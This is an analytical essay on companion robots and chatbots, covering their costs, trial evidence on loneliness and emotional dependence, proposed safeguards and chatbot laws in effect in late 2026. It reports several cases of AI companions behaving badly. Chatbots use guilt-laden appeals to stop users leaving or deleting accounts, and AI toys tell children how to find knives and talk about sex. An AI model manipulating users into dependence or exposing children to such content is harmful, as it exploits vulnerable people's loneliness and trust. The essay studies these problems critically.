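Moxie, a talking robot for children that sold for about $800, shows that a company whose robot uses a language model can still fail for lack of funding, as Anki did. In December 2024 its American manufacturer, Embodied, told customers that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last moment. Moxie's conversation depended on language models running on remote servers, so the closure threatened to leave families with a robot that no longer talked. We can't tell from the failed funding round whether children lost interest in Moxie or loved it but it still didn't bring in enough money.

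Most of the robots attracting attention in 2026 have even less of a track record. The Chinese company UBTech is marketing lifelike humanoids called U1. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes an advertising promise that the robot "will love you unconditionally." The U1 hasn't been on the market long enough for buyers to know whether its appeal lasts.

Realbotix has announced prices of $11,950 for a tabletop humanoid and $49,950 for a full-body one, down from around $200,000 for earlier models. It plans to build 1,000 robots for delivery in 2027, but that doesn't show how many people will buy them. Andrew Kiguel of Realbotix told Koetsier that owners should be able to reach the same AI companion through a laptop, a phone or a robot, much as a SIM card moves between phones. He also said the company could provide a tutor without a robot for $5 a month.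 At that rate, the tabletop robot costs as much as about 199 years of tutoring. If the companion is the same on every device, the company has to persuade people that the body alone is worth thousands of dollars.

*The Boston Dynamics spinout building robots you’ll actually want to hug* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes Dynamic Creatures, another new company, which has built prototypes of a lavender poodle and a mountain troll. It wants to start outside the home, working for businesses that own famous characters, and sees a place for its robots in theme parks and shopping malls. A theme park has new visitors every day, so a robot there can succeed even if each visitor would be bored with it in a week, whereas the Familiar, the silent furry robot due in 2027, will have to interest the same household for years.

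Investors put a record $18.6 billion into robotics and related AI companies in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures Garfinkle cites. With that much money available, a companion robot can stay on sale for years without being viable.

### A break-even calculation

A robot breaks even when the monthly fee covers its share of the hardware, the cost of conversation and the cost of support:

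Monthly fee = (hardware cost ÷ months kept) + (minutes talked per month × cost per minute) + monthly support

Suppose, for illustration, that a tabletop robot costs $400 to build and deliver, that speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis cost a total of 3 cents a minute, and that support costs $8 a month. At New York's 23 minutes a day, conversation would cost $20.70 per 30-day month. This may overestimate ElliQ's cost, because some of its lines are scripted. The table gives the monthly fee needed to break even if the customer pays nothing upfront.

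| Conversation per day | Kept 6 months | Kept 12 months | Kept 24 months | Kept 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $84 | $50 | $34 | $25 |
| 23 minutes | $95 | $62 | $45 | $37 |
| 60 minutes | $129 | $95 | $79 | $70 |

At 23 minutes a day and $40 a month, the company would need to keep a customer for almost three years. An initial payment of $250, the same as ElliQ's, would cut this to just over 13 months. The payment also discourages people who are only curious, who are the most likely to return a robot after a week.

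Returns could change the result considerably. If customers behaved like the Korean Americans who tried Hyodol, the company would have to deliver 41 robots to get 24 lasting users. If it couldn't reuse the returned robots, the hardware cost per lasting user would rise from $400 to $683. Refurbishing them would recover part of the difference but require more labour.

The calculation leaves out marketing, sales staff and the engineers who develop the software, so a real company would need to charge more. Support could also cost more than $8. Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ's users had technical problems, and they recommend telephone support and home visits by technicians. A single visit could use up several months of the support budget.

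### Long conversations and flat fees

Keeping a customer for longer spreads the cost of the hardware over more months, but it does not reduce the monthly cost of conversation. A $40 monthly fee leaves $32 after support, which covers about 36 minutes of conversation a day at 3 cents a minute. The company loses money every month on anyone who talks for longer than that, so its losses grow the longer that person stays. Someone who talks for an hour a day, for example, costs $62 a month in conversation and support.

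Under a flat fee, the most profitable customers are those who keep paying but talk little, just as gyms profit from members who seldom come. The people who get the most from conversation, perhaps because they have nobody else to talk to, are the least profitable. A company could respond by limiting conversations, giving heavy users a language model that is cheaper to run, or raising the price for everyone.

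If computing cost 1 cent a minute, the same $32 would cover about 107 minutes a day, more than most people are likely to use. A company could also run the model on the robot itself. This would remove much of the cost per minute but make the hardware more expensive, so the company would lose more when customers cancel early. Realbotix charges $5 for its tutor, which at 3 cents a minute covers less than six minutes of spoken tutoring a day, so the company must expect either lower costs or light use.

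Charging by the minute keeps a company from losing money on heavy users, but it also gives the company a reason to encourage heavy use. If it charged 5 cents a minute and each minute of conversation cost it 3 cents, someone who talked for two hours a day would earn it $72 a month after conversation costs, while someone who talked for ten minutes a day would earn it $6. Advertising and paid extras can create a similar incentive. The most profitable customer might then be someone who had become emotionally dependent on the robot.

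A flat fee only partly removes this incentive. The company no longer gains from each extra minute, but it still gains from a customer who feels unable to cancel. It could try to keep customers with a better robot or with manipulative pleas not to leave.

### Households, care providers and governments

Households provide the clearest test of the fourth premise, because the person who pays usually knows whether anyone still enjoys the robot and can compare it with an app on a phone they already own. If many households kept paying for a talking robot into a second or third year, that would be strong evidence that the robot is worth its price to them. But the published figures for ElliQ and Hyodol come mostly from people who got the robot free.

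Care providers have a different reason to buy, since a robot that saves staff time could pay for itself even if residents were only mildly fond of it. But a robot can also create work. Broadbent and colleagues found that doctors were too busy to read detailed daily reports from dozens of patients' robots. The company designed a weekly summary instead, and the paper argues that doctors need to be paid to read it. Companionship is also only a small part of care. Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire who is testing a wheeled care robot with a disabled couple, told ABC News that a caregiver "does way more than social companionship" (*A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home*, 2026).

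Governments can buy hundreds of robots at once and can compare them with services they already fund. The Illinois Department on Aging's *Current Rates* (2026) lists $28 a month for basic emergency monitoring, $40 a month for an automatic medicine dispenser and $30.80 for an hour of help at home. In Washington, an hour from a home care agency typically costs $35 to $48, according to the WA Cares Fund (2026). ElliQ's list price is therefore close to that of a medicine dispenser or one hour of human help a month. A robot that reminded people to take their medicine and kept them company could be good value at that price even if it reduced loneliness only a little, though it could not help them wash.

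Olsen also argues that ElliQ is cost-effective, pointing out that social isolation costs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, almost $7 billion. That figure doesn't show how much of the cost a robot could remove. New York also pays for the robots, while Medicare would keep much of any saving on hospital care.

If a public agency contracts for companion robots and judges them by interactions per day, the manufacturer has an incentive to raise that figure by making the robots speak more often, whether or not people want them to. The agency would learn more by asking how many people still choose to use their robot after a year, and by offering to collect it from those who don't.

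Public purchases also don't show whether the buyer values the relationship. Washington offers ElliQ as a "Smart Care Device" to support independent living, and a state could buy it for the reminders without caring whether anyone feels close to it. Skuler would reply that the relationship makes the reminders work, because people are more willing to listen to a robot they trust. Intuition Robotics could test this by giving some users an ElliQ with the same reminders but no small talk, then comparing how many people in each group still take its advice and want the robot a year later.

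## Emotional dependence on conversational companions

A customer who feels unable to give up a companion robot helps make such robots viable but may be worse off for owning one. The fifth premise, that the harms do not defeat the case for conversational robots, depends largely on how many people become dependent and how much it harms them. Almost all the research so far is on chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence of how robots would affect people.

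### Dependence, heavy use, attachment and addiction

Emotional dependence on a machine involves struggling to cut back and losing other parts of life to it, not just using it heavily. A retired man might chat with a robot for two hours a day but hardly think of it when he stays with his son, whereas a woman who talks to hers for 15 minutes might be unable to sleep without it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the similar point that the same amount of use can accompany either casual enjoyment or heavy reliance on the chatbot to control emotions. In Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes's survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use was among the factors associated with it.

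Dependence also differs from attachment in that it narrows a person's life, which a secure attachment, as Ainsworth described it, should widen. A person can be dependent without being attached, since someone might need to talk to a chatbot every night and not care which one.

Researchers disagree about whether dependence can amount to addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, reports that no official diagnosis exists for addiction to social chatbots. Researchers borrow the signs of other behavioural addictions, such as withdrawal and tolerance (needing more to get the same effect). Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted. They identified three patterns: escaping into role-play, treating a chatbot as a friend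 or partner, and asking it endless questions. Neuroscience News reports that they looked for signs such as failed attempts to quit and damage to work or relationships. These people evidently had a problem, but posts about addiction can't show how common it is. Someone who can't stop asking questions may also have no emotional tie to the chatbot.

Withdrawal is especially hard to recognise because it can resemble ordinary grief. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief and anger of Replika users who lost access to erotic role-play to withdrawal, but people also grieve when a close friend moves abroad, which isn't considered a sign of addiction. Someone who tries to stop using a companion and fails is a clearer case of addiction.

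Questionnaires can make dependence look very common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed "light to moderate dependence", but that figure depends on the researchers' cutoff for "light". *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* warns against treating its own score as a diagnosis or as an estimate of how many people have a problem.

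### Relief after a conversation

Conversation with a machine can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, describes a study in which people used an AI companion for a week. Throughout the week, they felt less lonely after using it. Those who sent more messages improved slightly more, although that link was only just statistically significant. In another study in the paper, talking to the companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much the companion would help.

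The comparison with YouTube suggests that the conversation brought the relief, rather than the passing of time or a break from other things. But the relief was momentary. If someone felt better after talking to the chatbot each evening but was just as lonely again by morning, a week of such measurements would show seven improvements even though none of them lasted. Quick relief may also lead people to return to the chatbot when they could have called a friend.

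The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips. In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she told the Association for Psychological Science that starving people should eat chips if they have nothing else, but shouldn't let chips replace better food. The comparison holds only if chatbots fail to reduce loneliness over longer periods, which several trials have tested.

### What four weeks of conversation do

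*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from MIT and ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

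Neither the voice nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. An engaging voice did not make people detectably more dependent than text did, which is mildly reassuring about social robots, since they have to speak aloud. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported some effects of voice and topic, so news stories from early 2025 may describe benefits and harms that the revised analysis does not support.

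People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is the trial's most quoted result, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. More conversation may have made people lonelier, lonelier people may have wanted more conversation, or something else, such as a bad month at work, may have led to both. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

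A French experiment did include a comparison group of people who carried on as usual. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any generative AI tool they liked. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365. Those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but by the end they reported more loneliness, less satisfaction with life and more signs of depression than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

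The French experiment is the best evidence that personal conversations with AI can cause harm, because Fréget and colleagues chose at random who would be asked to have them. They also registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that showed harm. Guingrich and Graziano found no effect on loneliness in their Replika trial, but the French experiment had about 68 times as many participants and could detect much smaller effects.

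The cause of the harm is less clear. Discussing one's private life every day at a researcher's request is unusual and might lower anyone's mood, even if they wrote in a notebook instead. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might prolong rumination and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend. Another group that wrote about its problems without AI would help separate the effect of dwelling on them from the effect of the chatbot.

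UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which Dunn and her colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted a real person were less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Many lonely people don't have someone to text, but the comparison is fair for a university deciding whether to give new students a chatbot or introduce them to each other.

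### Wanting more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* comes closer to measuring dependence than trials of loneliness, which do not show how many people would struggle to stop using a companion. Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford and her colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the numbers inside a language model as it ran, so that some versions were warm and tried to build a relationship while others were cold and formal.

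Kirk and her colleagues wanted to separate liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the urge to continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. At the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions.

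That pattern could also fit a healthy friendship, in which the excitement fades and the bond deepens. The researchers argue against this reading because participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by, and four weeks of conversation had no detectable psychological or social benefit. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, though, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Some sadness at an ending is normal and does not mean anyone would have found it hard to stop.

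The warmer versions had a small effect on reliance, raising it by less than 3 points. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information, so a high score could partly reflect good advice. The subject of conversation made a bigger difference. People who talked about emotional matters scored almost 9 points higher than people who talked about politics, and the gap grew over the month. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of personal conversation on dependence, but their trial was half the size and used a different measure.

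People liked moderately warm versions best and also became most attached to them. A company that adjusted its robot's manner to make customers as happy as possible would therefore probably make them more attached too, even without intending to.

### What happens over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. Feeling isolated also predicted more use later. These results suggest a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to a chatbot and then become lonelier.

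The evidence that chatbot use predicts later isolation is weaker than the evidence for the reverse, and it comes from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. That is plausible, but Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

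Repeated surveys are better evidence about cause than a single survey because they show which change came first. They still can't rule out a slow change in someone's life that affects both their chatbot use and their isolation. A woman whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in the spring and feel most isolated in the autumn, after her husband moves out, even though the chatbot didn't contribute to her isolation.

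Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). Of these users, 237 also shared their chats, a total of 464,687 messages. Only 12% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used the app more intensely reported higher well-being on average, while those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being.

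The gap in well-being was wider among people who disclosed more about themselves. This result attracted attention because disclosure in human friendships usually goes with closeness and better well-being. But the extra effect of disclosure was statistically significant only when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship by people's stated main purpose, not when they used people's own descriptions of the relationship.

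The chats also suggest that unhappiness may have come first. Many of the most revealing conversations were about emotional distress, and 18% were about suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was probably unhappy before opening the app. Diyi Yang, who led the research, told Stanford HAI in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey measured everyone only once, so it cannot show whether using AI made them lonelier. In the survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use a chatbot for company, and doing so did not appear to make up for the lower well-being that goes with having few people to turn to.

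### Whether chatbots replace people

In a longer study from Yang's group, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using chatbots. The most intense users at the start tended to remain so, and the most engaged users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The researchers attribute the lower well-being mainly to spending less time with people.

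The evidence only partly supports this. The estimated link between intense use and lower well-being was weak, and less time in person accounted for about 0.02 standard deviations of it. The remaining 0.06 or so was not statistically significant on its own, and most of it could be chance.

A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with others in person only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether intense users had started to see less of their friends or had seen little of them all along. The French experiment is better evidence of displacement, because people asked to talk to AI went on to spend less time with friends and family than those who were not.

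The follow-up may also have missed people who became badly dependent. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Intense users were less likely to return than others. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results for this, but no adjustment can show what happened to people who never answered the second survey.

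People were already talking less before language models came into common use. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer told the Association for Psychological Science that she and a colleague had analysed recordings of more than 2,000 people in 22 studies. The average number of words people spoke in a day fell by about 28% between 2005 and 2019. Some chatbot conversations may therefore take up time when people would not have been talking to anyone. A companion displaces human contact only if its user would otherwise have spent that time with people, which is more likely for a student with friends down the corridor than for a widow who usually spends her evenings watching television.

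### What makes it hard to stop

A chatbot is available at any hour, so a man who wakes at three in the morning worrying about money can talk to it while his sister is asleep. If it calms him, he will probably do the same the next night. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* argues that this kind of comfort becomes a problem when one digital system is the easiest or most predictable source of it, because people then have less reason to make the effort human relationships require. Constant availability also makes the chatbot useful, so a company cannot remove the risk without removing some of the benefit.

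A chatbot also rarely objects to anything. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access with steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. Friends get bored, disagree and need support themselves, which limits how long anyone can talk to them about one problem. With a chatbot, a person can go over the same grievance every night. Someone used to that may come to find friends hard work, though none of the trials above lasted long enough to show such a change.

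An agreeable chatbot can also encourage people to talk to each other. Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with AI, and the others talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, and the AI's supportive manner did not make the real conversation seem worse by comparison. A chatbot's effect on relationships may therefore depend as much on how people use it as on how agreeable it is.

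Some products discourage people from leaving. Neuroscience News reports that people deleting their Character.AI accounts saw a message that began "You'll lose everything" and mentioned "the love we shared". Zhang and colleagues also cite research by De Freitas and others on chatbots whose replies use emotional appeals or prolong the conversation. A robot could make such a plea harder to resist by lowering its head and speaking in a sad voice. Unlike constant availability, these tactics do nothing for the user, so a company could drop them without making its companion less useful.

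Making a companion less warm would not remove all the difficulty of giving it up. In Kirk's trial, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month even with versions of the AI that researchers had made cold and formal. Repeated conversation, or the knowledge that it was about to end, seems to have been enough to increase their sadness.

### Who is most at risk

People who fear rejection have a reason to prefer a companion that never rejects them. PsyPost describes a survey that linked this fear, which psychologists call attachment anxiety, to problematic use of conversational AI, including failed attempts to cut back. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and found that attachment insecurity and age affected how loneliness translated into intimacy with the companion. Both surveys questioned people only once, so companions may attract anxious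 people without making them more anxious. But heavy reliance could plausibly prolong the anxiety, because people who avoid rejection miss the chance to learn that most others are kinder than they fear.

Fang and colleagues also found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it, although people may come to trust a chatbot because they already depend on it. The customers who find a companion robot most appealing could therefore be the ones who need the most care.

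Loneliness alone is a less reliable predictor. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, lonelier participants did not report larger effects, perhaps because the researchers had chosen who got the chatbot. However, few people in such trials are severely isolated. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. This gap matters because companies and public agencies aim companion robots at this group.

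Children and teenagers have had less practice than adults at friendship and at controlling their own habits. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports on Drexel University research into online posts by Character.AI users aged 13 to 17, some of whom worried that their attachment had become unhealthy and was affecting their lives offline. Teenagers who post about overusing an app are not typical users, but some of them recognised the problem and still found it hard to stop.

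The four-year-old who felt rejected by the storytelling robot ELLA had misread a speech-recognition error, and a young child who makes that mistake might also take a robot's scripted affection as sincere. However, parents can put a robot away in a cupboard, and they can overhear it in the living room more easily than they can read what a teenager types to a chatbot in bed.

These studies offer almost no guidance on people with dementia, because they relied on participants who could fill in questionnaires week after week. The definition of dependence is also hard to apply. Someone who forgets each conversation cannot decide to have fewer, and may be unable to explain why she is upset when the robot is away for repair. She might also mistake it for a person, which makes the worry about deception more serious. Wendy Moyle's trial of the robot seal Paro limited residents to 15 minutes three times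 a week, so it doesn't show what would happen if a talking robot stayed in a resident's bedroom all day.

### A robot that speaks first

The trials on loneliness and dependence described above all used software without a robot body, and none tested a companion that started conversations throughout the day. They therefore cannot show whether ElliQ or a similar robot would make dependence more or less likely than a chatbot does.

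The closest evidence concerns augmented reality, which adds computer-generated figures to a view of the user's surroundings. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports that AI companions improved users' mental health but could weaken their relationships with other people, and that both effects were stronger in augmented reality than in text. If making a companion seem present in the room strengthens both effects, a robot might strengthen them further. Kian and colleagues found that students revealed more of their feelings to the robot Blossom over time, which gives this idea a little support. Neither study tested companions that speak first.

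A robot that starts conversations could be harder to cut back on than a chatbot. People who want to use a chatbot less can delete the app or leave it closed, as most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants did once their payments stopped. An owner whose robot greets her every morning has to keep refusing it or switch it off, which may feel unkind if the robot has a face. Dor Skuler says ElliQ starts most of its interactions, which would be worrying if many of its owners were trying to use it less.

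There are also reasons to expect a milder effect. ElliQ's active users in New York spent less than half an hour a day with it, which leaves plenty of time for other people. The robot stays at home when its owner goes out, and visiting relatives can see how the owner behaves with it. Its manufacturer also decides what it says when it starts a conversation. A robot that suggests phoning a friend could increase contact with people, while one that says it has been lonely would probably reduce it.

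Displacement may also be less of a danger for the people who receive such robots now. In the French experiment, people ate more dinners alone, which is only possible for those who sometimes have company at dinner. An older person who already eats every meal alone has less company to lose. The greater risk may be that her relatives visit less often because they believe the robot is keeping her company. Researchers could not detect that with questionnaires about her own habits, so they would need to count visits and phone calls as well.

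On this evidence, the fifth premise is defensible for a narrow group of people who have little company and can give the robot up if they want to, but much weaker for households in general. The French experiment also counts against companies that justify a robot by claiming that conversation with AI reduces loneliness, because such conversation increased loneliness over the four weeks.

The registered trial of ElliQ against a waiting list could show whether the robot reduces loneliness, but not how much of any effect comes from the robot starting conversations. To test that, researchers could give two groups the same robot and let it start conversations in only one of them. They would need to record how much time people spent with friends and family before the robot arrived and again after six months, then ask everyone to go a week without it. The people who found that week hardest, and who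 had also stopped seeing friends since the robot arrived, would be the clearest cases of dependence.

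## Safeguards against dependence and loss of service

Companies and lawmakers have already introduced reminders, time limits and crisis referral to protect people who talk to companion chatbots, without waiting for trials of robots that start conversations. Some of the laws also apply to robots. Most of the evidence for these measures is indirect, and the measures don't help an owner whose robot stops talking because its maker has closed.

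### Reminders that the companion is a machine

A reminder that a robot is a machine can correct a false belief, which matters for young children and anyone else who might think it is alive. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, go further in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, writing that people who clearly know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become emotionally dependent on it. They give no data, and several cases suggest otherwise. The married father who grieved for the knight in his role-play knew that she was lines of code, and Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA.

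Reminders that a robot isn't a person could do harm. A widow who talks to a robot because nobody else is there already knows this, and hearing it while she talks about her husband may make her feel lonelier. Someone with dementia might forget each reminder and find the next one just as upsetting. The large trials of chatbots and loneliness did not vary reminders, so they can't show how often reminders do harm.

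The timing of reminders may matter more than their frequency. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes Liu Xiaochun, an academic who proposes that the system remind users when they begin to confuse it with a real relationship. People who aren't confused would then get no reminders, but the software would have to recognise confusion, and chatbots often misjudge what people feel. A short reminder in the robot's morning greeting would be simpler and would not interrupt anyone.

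### Breaks and time limits

Time limits would help most if long use caused the harm, but the trial by Fang and colleagues could not show that it did. In the French experiment, asking participants to have just one personal conversation a day increased their loneliness, so a limit of several hours may be too high to prevent this.

Usage limits suit robots especially badly. ElliQ's users mostly have brief exchanges with it, so they would rarely see a reminder set to appear after two or three hours of continuous use, even if some of them were deeply dependent on the robot. A strict daily limit would affect more people but might cut someone off when they most need to talk. For a robot that starts conversations, a better option may be to let owners limit how often it speaks first, which could reduce use without preventing anyone from talking to the robot when they want to.

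### Goodbyes and other people

Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found that chatbots on popular companion apps answered about four in ten farewells with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In their experiments, some of these appeals increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance more than enjoyment, and the appeals also made them more inclined to give up the app. Replacing the appeals with a neutral goodbye would therefore take away little that users value.

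A goodbye can also be too abrupt, as it was for a four-year-old who felt rejected by the storytelling robot ELLA. Where possible, a robot should let its owner end the conversation, and it should tell the owner when a fault has ended it.

Dunn's experiment on preparing for difficult conversations also provides some support for encouraging people to talk to each other. But the students who became less lonely in her other trial had a real person to text. If a robot's owner has nobody to call, suggesting that she call a friend may only remind her of that. A care programme could make the advice useful by giving the robot a list of local events and a volunteer's telephone number.

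### Crisis referral

Many people tell AI companions about suicidal thoughts, so a companion needs some way to direct them to help. This may be harder for a talking robot than for a text chatbot because the robot must first recognize speech correctly. If it misses a "not", or mistakes dialogue in a television drama for its owner's speech, it may raise a false alarm. Someone who has had an ambulance arrive for no reason may stop confiding in the robot, or in anyone else.

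Reading out a crisis hotline number is of little use to someone who cannot easily reach a phone, but a connected robot could offer to place the call. From July 2027, companies in California must report how many crisis referrals they issue each year. This count will measure how often their software responded to a possible crisis, but not whether anyone got help.

### When the service ends

A robot that runs its own language model can keep talking after its maker closes. Nobody can change its persona remotely, so it avoids updates like the one that upset Replika's users. But it needs a more powerful computer or a smaller model, and nobody will correct its faults or update its crisis advice once the company has gone. A cheaper compromise is to use a server for normal conversation and keep a small model on the robot for greetings and reminders if the server becomes unavailable. Owners also need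 a backup of the robot's memory, because a broken storage chip could erase years of shared history.

Before its servers closed, Moxie's maker offered an update that let the robot connect to a different server, and former engineers released OpenMoxie, software that families could run on a home computer. This kept some robots talking, but families had to install the update in time, maintain the software and arrange their own access to a commercial language model. An enthusiastic parent can do this, but many 85-year-olds living alone would need the organisation that supplied the robot to do it for them.

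Advance notice that a service will end gives families time to prepare, which Jibo's owners hardly had. It won't prevent grief, and some of that grief may start before the service ends, as the last week of Kirk's trial suggests.

The research on grieving chatbot users suggests that a company should give a firm date for shutting down a robot's service, so that owners don't keep hoping to reverse the decision, and let them choose when to have their last conversation. The company could also have the robot start fewer conversations over several weeks while a relative or care worker visits more often. This gradual reduction is reasonable, but the research did not test it.

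### The law in December 2026

Most of these laws address chatbots, but several have definitions broad enough to include a robot.

| Law | Status | Breaks and time limits | Notice before service ends | Does it apply to a talking robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Reminder every 3 hours for known minors | No rule | Yes, if it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
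| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026; main duties start in July 2027 | For children, 1 hour a session and 2 hours a day by default | No rule | Yes, on the same definition |
| California SB 867 | Signed in September 2026; ban due to run from January 2027 until 2031 | Not relevant | Not relevant | Only if it is a toy for under-16s |
| New York, Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | Reminder every 3 hours | No rule | Yes, if it meets a three-part test |
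| China's interim measures | In force since July 2026 | Reminder every 2 hours | Required, with no set length | Probably, if it imitates a person and offers continuing emotional interaction |
| EU AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation since February 2025; disclosure duty since August 2026 | No rule | No rule | Yes, as an AI system |

California's basic law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers any AI system with a natural-language interface that gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. It excludes a stand-alone voice assistant only if the device neither sustains a relationship nor tends to evoke emotional responses. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes a borderline case, a 78-year-old retired teacher in China who has asked her smart speaker about the weather every day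 for two years and thanks it. Under California's law, her speaker would probably count as an assistant and ElliQ as a companion. The law probably would not cover the Familiar, which does not speak.

This law gives adults little protection. A company must disclose that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. That could apply to a humanoid with a lifelike face but is unlikely to apply to a robot that looks like a lamp. The company must also have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

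SB 1119 will give children much more protection. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must switch off lasting memory and push notifications by default, and only a parent can change those settings. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Companies will need independent audits too, but those with revenue under $500 million, which would include most makers of companion robots, are exempt until 2032.

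SB 1119 also deletes the existing three-hour reminder for minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect in January 2027, six months before the new protections for children begin.

California's toy ban is stricter. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) mentions AI plush toys that explained how to light matches and find knives, and talked about sex. The law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling a toy with a companion chatbot, and defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. The ban would probably rule out a robot playmate such as Moxie, but the maker of a reading robot could argue that its product is for learning. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban applies however many safeguards the manufacturer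 adds. The criticism is fair because a company that builds a safer toy gains nothing from it in California until the ban expires.

New York General Business Law's *Definitions* defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks emotional questions without being prompted and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's definition is slightly broader because it mentions neither memory nor unprompted questions. A robot that waits for its owner to speak might therefore be covered by California's law but not New York's.

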